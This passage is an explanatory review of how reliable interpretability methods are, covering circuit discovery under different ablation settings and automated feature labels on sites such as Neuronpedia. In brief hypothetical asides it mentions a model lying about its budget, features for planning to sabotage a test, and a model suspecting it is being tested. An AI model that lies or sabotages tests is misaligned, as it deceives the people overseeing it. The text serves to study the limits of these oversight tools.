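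Some of these combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours "Mary" more than the whole model does, so something outside the circuit must be reducing the model's preference for the right answer. A score below zero means that the circuit favours "John". The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, with connections ablated at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

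The order of the arithmetic also affects a circuit's score. Suppose the whole model favours the right name by 4 points on one sentence and 1 point on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Averaging the points first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the points first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

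They also found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace most extreme scores to dividing the circuit's preference by the whole model's. If the whole model favours "Mary" by 0.01 and the circuit favours her by 0.51, the score is 5,100%, although the two differ by only half a point. If the model favours her by 4 and the circuit by 3, the score is 75%, but the error is twice as large. In GPT-2 small and another small model, Wu and colleagues found the worst scores on prompts where the whole model had almost no preference. This makes the outliers less worrying, but it doesn't explain why the typical score changes with the ablation.

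Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that used ablation to locate behaviour in language models, and no two used the same combination of settings.

### Why zero and resample ablation measure different things

Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input. It can lead researchers to include different connections in a circuit than they would if they replaced the activation with zero, even when they know exactly how the model works.

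Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a short program instead of training. After each character of a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that were "x", so it outputs a quarter at the end of "xaab". One of the model's connections runs directly from the input to the only attention head in use, and the head uses only the position of each character from that connection.

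A connection that carries only the positions of characters in a text can appear unnecessary under resample ablation and essential under zero ablation. Resample ablation replaces what the connection carries with what it would carry for another text. The third character is still third in the other text, so nothing changes. Zero ablation erases the positions, which the model needs for its task. Both results are correct, because resample ablation tests whether a connection carries information that differs between inputs, while zero ablation tests whether it carries anything the model needs.

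This had already misled researchers about their tools. An earlier team had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on this model. Their list of connections was correct for zero ablation, but the methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it, so all three seemed to miss some of the connections. Miller and colleagues matched the list to the ablation the methods used, adapted two of the methods to work on connections, and got a perfect result from all three.

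In the "Mary and John" task, the three-name sentences also call for a name at the end. Replacing activations with values from those sentences preserves whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name, so the resulting circuit covers only the choice between names. A researcher would need zero ablation to include the part that makes GPT-2 predict a name rather than some other word.

The choice of replacement activations could change a safety claim. Suppose an evaluator wants to know why a model lies about its budget, and takes the replacement activations from prompts where it lies about its schedule. Any component that makes the model lie in general is active in both cases, so it could be missing from the circuit. The evaluator might then report that the lying depends on a few components that handle budgets.

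Newer tools still have this problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports twelve circuits found with a new toolkit, two in each of six model families, and tests each one in two ways. When activations from other prompts replaced those in the rest of the model, every circuit scored at least 0.91, and six scored exactly 1. When zeros replaced them, the scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2, both on the "Mary and John" task. An analyst whose software ran only the first test would call all twelve circuits a success, including the Gemma circuit that would count as a failure under the second.

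### Running every combination of seven choices

These experiments changed a few settings at a time. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every defensible combination of analysis choices, such as method, ablation type, metric and cut-off, and reports how the results vary. Each complete combination is called a specification.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used this method to test whether a circuit could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of what people need to interpret the outputs. It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, so the test concerns a hypothetical provider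 who decides to include one in the documentation.

The model and task were again GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. Mahale took every option for the seven choices from published code and registered the plan before the main run. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim, based on whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. This allowed nine possible claims, such as "late layers, sparse".

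The plan contained 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives for scoring connections crashed on the library's standard task, which left 15,840 specifications to run. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different claims. If N specifications produce claims, and n of them produce a particular claim, then

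flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1),

where the sum covers all the different claims. A second measure is the commonest claim's share, which is its n divided by N.

Suppose ten specifications produce three claims, split 5, 3 and 2. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one specification and then another, and the two claims match in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them. The flip rate is therefore 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. Two analysts who choose two different specifications at random will disagree more than two-thirds of the time, even though the most common claim's share is 0.5.

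For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%, where the maximum possible with nine claims is about 89%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", had a 41.1% share, followed by "late layers, sparse" with 28.5%. A regulator who received one document making each claim would have contradictory accounts of which layers mainly produce the same behaviour in the same model.

Simpler claims flipped less often, but they still flipped frequently. The simplest statement for a person affected by a decision had only two versions, yet it flipped for 39.5% of pairs. Removing circuit size from the full claim, which left only the layers, gave a flip rate of 57.3%.

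Mahale also calculated what would happen if everyone agreed on one of the choices and continued to vary the rest.

| Choice | Options planned | Flip rate if everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Contrasting prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
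| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Fixing the metric reduced disagreement the most, but fixing any single setting did not come close to eliminating it. Choosing which settings to standardise by their effect on circuit size could easily lead to the wrong choice. Fixing the type of ablation lowered the flip rate by only three percentage points, and fixing the contrasting prompts lowered it by two, even though the combination of the two explained 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale).

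### Tiny circuits and huge ones

The 73.2% comes from one small model and one task. A larger model has more layers and components on which claims can differ, but its components might also have more clearly separated roles, and Mahale doesn't predict whether the figure would rise or fall. By August 2026 Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, but had not run it, and a test on a second task was still only planned. No result from the replication appears to have been published since.

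Of the specifications that ran, 52% failed to produce a claim, and the failure rate varied widely between metrics. With comprehensiveness, which generally measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed, only 13 of 3,960 specifications failed. With sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, 78% failed. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the claims, instead of the quarter that Mahale had planned. We can't tell what the flip rate would have been if the failure rate had been the same for every metric.

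Circuit size complicates the result even more. The model has 32,491 connections. A third of the surviving specifications selected a circuit with 10 connections, and more than a quarter selected one with 10,000. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same claim. Judging by the counts, that claim was almost certainly "early layers, distributed", which had only 3,107 cases in total. Most of the "late layers, sparse" claims probably came from circuits with 10 connections.

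The two claims therefore disagree about early and late layers largely because one is about tiny circuits and the other is about huge ones. Both could be accurate, since the ten most important connections might lie near the output while a circuit with almost a third of the model's connections lies mostly elsewhere. Documents that mentioned only the layers, and not the circuit sizes, would still mislead a regulator.

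When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to about 27%, a larger drop than agreement on any of the seven choices would bring. The headline flip rate therefore mostly measures disagreement about how large a circuit to report.

The 27% figure is an average over two very different groups of circuits. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections never flipped, as expected, because even a random circuit of that size touches every component in the model. For circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. People are more likely to read and publish circuits in this range, so 27% probably understates how much claims about those circuits would vary. Even so, the small circuits were far from random. At ten connections, their flip rate was 45%, compared with 73% for random circuits.

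Mahale also gives every specification equal weight. Each option comes from published code, but a competent analyst wouldn't necessarily choose every combination. On the other hand, the grid contains only the options that one software library offers, and adding other defensible ones could raise or lower the flip rate.

### Other prompts from the same task

An analyst can keep every setting the same and still get a different circuit by using other prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and used each dataset to search for a circuit. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

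The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 56%, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits also gave a different answer from the whole model on 44% of prompts, so many were poor explanations as well as unstable ones.

Changing the settings had larger effects. In one task, a model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections. Méloux and colleagues then took the median of each connection's scores across prompts instead of the sum, and replaced activations with values from a contrasting prompt instead of an average. The new circuit had 10 connections, only three of which were in the first circuit (an overlap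 of 8.6%). The two circuits made errors on 19% and 20% of prompts, so an analyst who checked only the error rate would have no reason to prefer either.

For indirect object identification in the same model, two settings produced circuits that shared one connection. This is weaker evidence, because neither circuit explains the behaviour. Both disagreed with the whole model on 69% of prompts.

Some of the instability comes from how the software scores connections, and better methods can reduce it. Méloux and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG, which moves the input gradually from one prompt to a contrasting one and multiplies the total change in an activation by the average sensitivity of the output along the way. Suppose an activation stays the same in the first half of the move, when the output's sensitivity to it is 5 points per unit, then rises by 10 in the second half, when the sensitivity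 is 1. EAP-IG gives the connection a score of 10 × (5 + 1)/2 = 30. The method Wu and colleagues propose multiplies each change by the sensitivity at the time, which gives 0 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 10. In their tests with resampled prompts, this method's circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable.

They could not fix another problem, which is that models seem to use different circuits for different sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in a task where the verb must agree with its subject, as in "The book on the table" or "The books on the table". The circuits fell into two groups that matched the templates, with almost no overlap between the groups.

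Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 80% when they paraphrased prompts, but they did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task. They also averaged scores over whole datasets, which could hide differences between templates. If Wu and colleagues are right, an analyst who uses a toolkit's example prompts will find the circuit for those templates and may wrongly call it the circuit for the task. If a team then turned off this circuit to prevent some behaviour, the behaviour might return when users phrased their requests differently.

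### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. If that is true of the circuits compared here, the low overlaps would matter less, because we have so far treated a change in the circuit as a change in the explanation.

Very different circuits can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits chose the right name in the "Mary and John" task every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Because the second search penalized overlap, the result can't show how often ordinary searches would find such a pair.

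When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the model, the remainder chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit. A connection's effect evidently depends on which other parts of the model are running. So the existence of many possible circuits doesn't mean the model has spare copies to fall back on.

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) report a similar result in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed running state forward instead of looking back at earlier words. They identified heads that respond strongly to the start of a text, and removing these greatly worsened the model's predictions there. Removing a second set of heads that barely overlapped with the first had at least as large an effect. An analyst who found either set alone might have called it the circuit responsible.

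Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for a single mechanism behind different circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A prompt might be "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for a word and the model should continue with D. They varied how common the words were in the training data and searched each model three times under each of five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

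Common and rare words led to measurably different circuits, which could be taken as evidence that the models process them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the connections found only for one group of words to a core that all the conditions shared. These connections improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

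Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches. Yet across the models, a circuit from one search did almost exactly as well on another search's test prompts as on its own. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another. The tests distinguished the two rules where ablation confirmed that they used different components.

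Part of the result still depended on the settings. With resample ablation, the extra connections were slightly but significantly more useful for the words they came from. With average values, the advantage was no longer significant, and with zeros it almost vanished. The result with zeros is weak evidence because zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference to appear.

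The result also depended on whether the test kept only individual connections or all of a selected component's outgoing connections. Suppose a circuit contains only the connection from head A to head B. The stricter test preserves that connection alone, while the looser one also preserves A's connections to every other component. For the largest model's shared core, the looser test gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ablating connections gave a higher score than ablating whole heads, so analysts can't apply a standard correction to one kind of score.

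Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse analysis were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether they got an example right 60% of the time, but they would have agreed almost as often by luck. Cohen's kappa takes luck into account:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement by luck).

If two circuits are each right on 70% of examples, for unrelated reasons, both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58% by chance. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the circuits agreed on 60% of examples instead, their kappa would be (0.60 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.05. Mahale's kappa was 0.015.

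This is a good reply to the claim that every specification finds a version of the same mechanism, but it is less convincing against Bayat Makou and colleagues because they studied better circuits. In the four larger models, their circuits kept at least 80% of the whole model's accuracy on the words used to find them. Mahale's smallest circuits were right 51% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two names at random. When two circuits are both close to guessing, their successes will be unrelated whatever mechanism the model uses. Mahale's largest circuits reached 95% accuracy and agreed on about 92% of examples, though kappa remained low because their few errors rarely coincided.

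The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words and kept one method, so their results don't show that circuits found with different metrics or types of ablation would share a mechanism. When they tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, so in that case the choice of method determined whether the circuit worked.

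Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the analysts found different mechanisms. But an analyst who names particular heads or layers is making a claim about structure, which a circuit with the same behaviour but different components can still contradict. A team that used such a claim to choose which heads to monitor could monitor different parts of the model depending on the tool's settings, even if every circuit performed the task perfectly.

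### When analysts share a default

Researchers may agree about circuits far more often than the flip rate suggests, because they don't choose their settings at random. Two analysts may both use the software's defaults.

Suppose 90% of analysts keep a toolkit's default settings, and those settings always produce the same claim for a given model and set of prompts. Two analysts working independently will both keep the defaults 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they will agree at least that often, even if no other setting supports the claim. If 5% of the alternative settings support it, the two analysts will agree about 82% of the time. Five analysts would all report the same claim at least 59% of the time.

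If a share p of analysts keep the default, two analysts chosen at random will agree at least p² of the time. That minimum is 25% when half keep it and 98% when 99% do. Two specifications drawn at random from Mahale's grid agree only 27% of the time. A popular default could turn this disagreement into an apparent consensus without making the claim more accurate. Repeating an analysis with the same settings can catch a typing error or a faulty copy of the data, but it can't show whether the claim depends on the default.

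The 90% is hypothetical, since nobody has counted how many circuit researchers keep the defaults. But even researchers who study instability use them. Méloux and colleagues ran the EAP-IG library with its default hyperparameters except where they say otherwise. Mahale used the library that Miller and colleagues released, as did Bayat Makou and colleagues, so a fault in that software could affect both sides of their disagreement.

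A default can also make two models look alike. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in mathematical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections of a certain kind. On proofs that both models solved, the lists overlapped by 67%, which looks like good evidence that the models rely on many of the same heads.

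Many heads had equal scores, however, and the software broke ties by taking heads in list order. Suppose 100 heads tie for first place in both models. Taking the first ten gives the same heads each time, an overlap of 100%. Picking ten at random for each model typically gives one head in common, an overlap of about 5%. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap in their experiment fell from 67% to 3%, although the circuits and the scores had not changed.

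An analyst could easily use such a rule without knowing it, because sorting functions have to put tied items in some order. If the analyst had already judged certain heads safe in the ordinary model, the 67% might have seemed like a reason to extend that judgement to the other model. Rerunning the same code would not have revealed the rule's effect, because the result would again have been 67%.

Other findings in the study were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked models with different training histories by the size of their circuits. For each type of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or changed how the graph represented attention. But for one type, it changed when they relaxed the limit on how much ablation could worsen the model's predictions from 0.04 to 0.08. Analysts who all used the same limit would have agreed on a ranking, but they would have had to compare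 results across limits to see that it depended on their choice.

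## How reliable the labels and pages describing features are

Features usually come with labels, whereas the attention heads in a circuit are identified only by number. Labels make a graph that runs from "Dallas" to "say a capital" easy to follow, but most readers will trust them without checking, because checking a label means reading the texts it was based on. On public websites, a language model usually writes the label, and the site's default settings determine which texts the model receives.

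### A feature page on Neuronpedia

The website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature of the autoencoders it hosts. Feature 585 in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B has the label "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations". Small print under the label lists the method (oai_token-act-pair) and the model that wrote it (GPT-4o mini). It also shows that a bot triggered the process, so nobody had to look at the feature for the label to appear.

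The example texts on this page come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The examples on another Neuronpedia page come from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. That page also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, starting with "liness" (as in "cleanliness"), and the tokens it makes less likely.

A sample of 3.1 million tokens is small for a language model. A feature that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 73% chance of never firing in it. Ordinary web pages are also unlikely to contain text that activates a feature for, say, planning to sabotage a test, so a safety evaluator may find the fewest examples for the features most relevant to safety.

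Neuronpedia's labelling methods give the labelling model different information. `oai_token-act-pair` is named after OpenAI, whose researchers published an automatic labelling method in 2023 that gave the labelling model a list of tokens with the activation beside each one. `eleuther_acts_top20` uses the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly. `np_max-act-logits`, which imitates a method of Anthropic's, provides the token with the strongest activation in each text, the 24 tokens (about 18 words) around that activation, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. If a feature fires because the user mentioned being a child three sentences earlier, the mention may be outside those 24 tokens, and the labelling model would not receive it.

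The choice of labelling model also matters. With np_max-act-logits, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one feature of Gemma-2-2B "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". The example text shown with both labels comes from a description of a medical study and contains the phrase "non-consecutively included", so Gemini's label describes letters in the text and GPT-4.1 nano's describes its subject. Another feature's label begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms", which looks like part of the labelling model's working left in by mistake. Models sometimes agree, as when Gemini and Claude 3.5 Haiku both labelled one feature of Llama-3.1-8B "consciousness".

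### What the strongest examples leave out

Labels based on the strongest examples can be badly wrong even when they fit every one of those examples. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts, and the 20 strongest all concern tax fraud. The labelling model writes "tax fraud", and a reader who checks the label against those 20 texts finds a perfect match. But if only 98 of the other 980 texts concern tax fraud, the label fits just 118 of the 1,000, or 11.8%.

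If a company used this feature as an alarm, 88% of the alarms would be false. It could avoid the false alarms by ignoring all but the 20 strongest activations, but then it would miss 98 of the 118 texts about tax fraud (83%). The company could not learn about this tradeoff from the label.

Showing three texts drawn at random from the 1,000 by default would almost always expose the problem, because there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one had nothing to do with tax fraud.

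Researchers have known about this weakness since they began labelling features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested labels on random fragments of text as well as on the strongest examples, and concluded that choosing the strongest examples did not explain the features' high scores. This is reassuring about the average feature in the small models it studied, but someone who sees only the strongest examples for one feature can't use it to judge that feature's label.

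### Scoring a label

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI released software for writing and scoring labels in bulk. It treats a label as a rule for predicting when the feature fires, and such a rule can fail by being too broad or too narrow. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

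EleutherAI compared several tests, each of which gives a language model the label and a task.

| Test | Task for the scoring model |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature fires on every token |
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it |
| Generation | Write ten passages that activate it |

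Simulation was the established method, but at 2024 prices it cost about $4,700 per million features with a cheap model, while detection or fuzzing cost $125. The difference matters because a single collection of autoencoders can contain over a million features.

The score depends on which texts the tester uses. If we test the "tax fraud" label on the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly and 20 unrelated ones, its accuracy is 100%. If we instead draw the activating texts from the whole range of activation strengths, its accuracy is 11.8% on those texts and 100% on the unrelated ones. The average is 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. EleutherAI drew texts from the whole range and found that labels written from the strongest examples were too narrow, and that labels written from a sample of all the activating texts did better.

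Random counterexamples are too easy, however. If one unrelated passage in 200 contains "stop" in some other context, a test with 20 random passages has a 90% chance of including no such passage. The label "the word 'stop'" would then get a perfect score despite being too broad. EleutherAI suggested using passages that activate similar features instead, but reported its early results only in an appendix. When it asked a model to write new passages from 300 labels, for a significant fraction of them, none of the passages activated the feature. Either those labels lacked some important context or the model wasn't good enough at writing the passages.

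Another detail to check is how the score combines the two kinds of error. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for the score in SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders:

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m].

Here M is the number of test passages, y_m is 1 if passage m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷ_m is the scoring model's prediction. The score is the share of correct predictions. If 2 of 14 passages activate the feature, a model that predicts 0 for every passage scores 86%. The same model would score 50% on EleutherAI's average of the two rates.

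Some features can't get a good label from any selection of activating texts, because they are easier to describe by their effect on the output. EleutherAI found a feature that fired mostly on function words and punctuation, with no pattern in the words before them. Its labelling model couldn't describe the feature until it received the list of tokens that the feature promoted, which included "her", "she" and "herself". A method that omits this list, as OpenAI's original format did, would probably label the feature "punctuation", and an auditor looking for gender bias would have no reason to click on it.

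### Testing features without labels

A bad score might mean that the feature is incoherent, or that the label poorly describes a coherent feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, removed the label from the test. They object that written labels add settings, such as how many examples the labelling model receives, that are likely to affect the results.

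Paulo and Belrose's test uses five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that activates only other features. The rater has to pick the odd one out, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated strongly with theirs (0.83).

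When the four passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, human accuracy rose to 78%. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but stayed well above guessing throughout the range. Real features are therefore less misleading on average than the one in the "tax fraud" example, but a page that shows only the strongest texts still makes them look more consistent than they are.

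Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. They took five passages that activate the feature, four from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to pick out the weak one. If strength made no difference to meaning, the model would be right about 20% of the time, but it was right 51% of the time. They conclude that most features can't be simple on/off indicators of a single concept, so a label such as "tax fraud" may leave out changes in meaning as well as in degree.

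Across features, fuzzing scores correlated more strongly with the human results (0.77) than detection scores did (0.48). Someone who used detection to decide which features to trust would often pick the wrong ones. The human baseline is limited because it comes only from the two researchers who designed the test.

### Labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores depend on what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with randomised weights. In many settings, features from the randomised models got label scores similar to those from the trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed both sets of activations about equally well.

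Labels for features in a random network can be accurate. The word "Paris" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers transform those numbers in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore easily produce a feature that fires on "Paris", and the label "Paris" will predict the feature's behaviour very well. The label describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned.

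A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts that the model uses. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are, since a random network could also produce a feature for a single word. Their result does not show that features from trained models are meaningless. A feature that fires on the same idea in English, Korean and computer code would be hard to explain as something a random network could also produce.

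*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, so it found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative explanation. The "tax fraud" feature, for example, might fire on the word "fraud" whatever the sentence means. Testing it on a sentence about a film called *Fraud* would help to decide between the two explanations.

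### An experiment with 40 features

The worst scores come from a small experiment that an independent researcher posted on a forum in 2026. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* tested labels for 40 random features from a 262,000-feature autoencoder built for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels from each feature's five strongest examples on Neuronpedia. The usual method uses 20, but that would have left too few examples for testing. A second Claude model then used the labels to separate the next ten examples from texts that activated other features.

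Detection and fuzzing scores were both close to chance. On a third measure, which compares the meanings of labels and texts, about 40% of the labels were closer to texts that did not activate the feature than to texts that did.

One label mentioned Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods. The feature's three strongest examples were about making money on Redbubble, but the fourth resembled a page from an online honey shop, the seventh came from the release notes for a software fix, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit.

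The researcher wrote that "the label generation methods or the evals are somewhat broken", and called the split between the first five examples and the next ten inadequate because labels written from the top examples tend to miss weaker ones. All the tests also measured only whether a label matched the texts that activate a feature, but the features came from about two-thirds of the way through the model, where many might be easier to describe by their effects on later layers.

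There are other reasons to be cautious. The sixth to fifteenth examples were still near the top of the list, so weak activations alone may not explain the failure. Paulo and Belrose also got results far above chance, though with a different test and a much smaller model. The researcher could have checked the scoring by handwriting a label for an obvious feature. If that label had also scored near chance, the fault would lie in the scoring. Without that control, the experiment gives good reason to check labels on this autoencoder but is a poor estimate of how many are wrong.

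### Live tests and interventions

Neuronpedia's developers know that the strongest examples can mislead, and they let users enter their own text to see where a feature fires. This is a good way to catch a label that is too broad. A user who doubts the "clean up" label can try "tidy up", "clean water" and "clean up" in a few seconds. It is less useful for finding topics missing from a label, because the user has to guess them, and few people investigating Redbubble would think to enter a sentence about a bandit.

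Interventions test whether switching a feature off or strengthening it changes the output as its label implies. EleutherAI considers such tests necessary for features like the one that promotes "she" and "her". But they provide little evidence about when a feature fires. Strengthening the "she" and "her" feature would make the model write about women even if the feature mostly fires on commas in normal use.

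*Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post critical of the field, points out that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts. A feature can pass a check by intervention and still be a worse tool for changing a model's behaviour than a method that needs no feature labels.

### Descriptions in prose

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative to labels that describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to recover the activation from the text alone. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

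FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) ÷ (error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation, so the researchers did not have to rely on the descriptions alone.

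The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that statements repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and used the difference to steer a poem, the rhyme changed only about half the time. The software samples each description at random, so the same activation can produce different text on a second run. A user who reads only one description of one token skips the checks that the developers rely on.

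A description can allow accurate reconstruction and still be false. The two networks learn together, so they could develop a code in which "banana" stands for French text and "pear" for German. The second network would then recover the activation from a description that made no sense to a human reader. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both networks on summaries written by Claude, and the descriptions retain their style. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much these summaries matter, using the model Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions were fairly robust to irrelevant statements in the summaries. But when the summaries were entirely implausible, 99.3% of the statements in the descriptions were implausible too, and the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as usual.

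The starting summaries are a default that users of a ready-made autoencoder can't see or change. That experiment shows that a high FVE is no evidence that Anthropic's descriptions are true. It doesn't show that they are mostly false, because Claude's summaries are far more sensible than the ones it used.

One proposed remedy is to reward the first network for accurate statements. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post whose full paper is still in preparation, reports that this works. A fact-checker can check whether a king's name appears in the text, but it can't look up whether the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect evidence for that question. The descriptions mentioned a suspected test more often on evaluations than on real conversations, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic.

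Neuronpedia has also used these autoencoders to label features by giving the first network a feature's direction instead of an activation. Neuronpedia calls this method "super unscientific" because the network was never trained on such directions.

### Features or neurons

All these labels and scores depend on an earlier default of describing features instead of the model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few current tools use neurons. Most use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or prose descriptions.

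Researchers had good reason to move away from neurons, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders that split the model's 512 neurons into from 512 to 131,072 features, and studied a set of 4,096 in detail. They also published a browser that showed the texts that activated each feature and the feature's effects on the output. Neuronpedia's pages follow the same pattern.

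In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped to find some of the original examples of tangled neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many apparent exceptions came from the tools. For example, one neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to have unrelated jobs. Often it was detecting that the word "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

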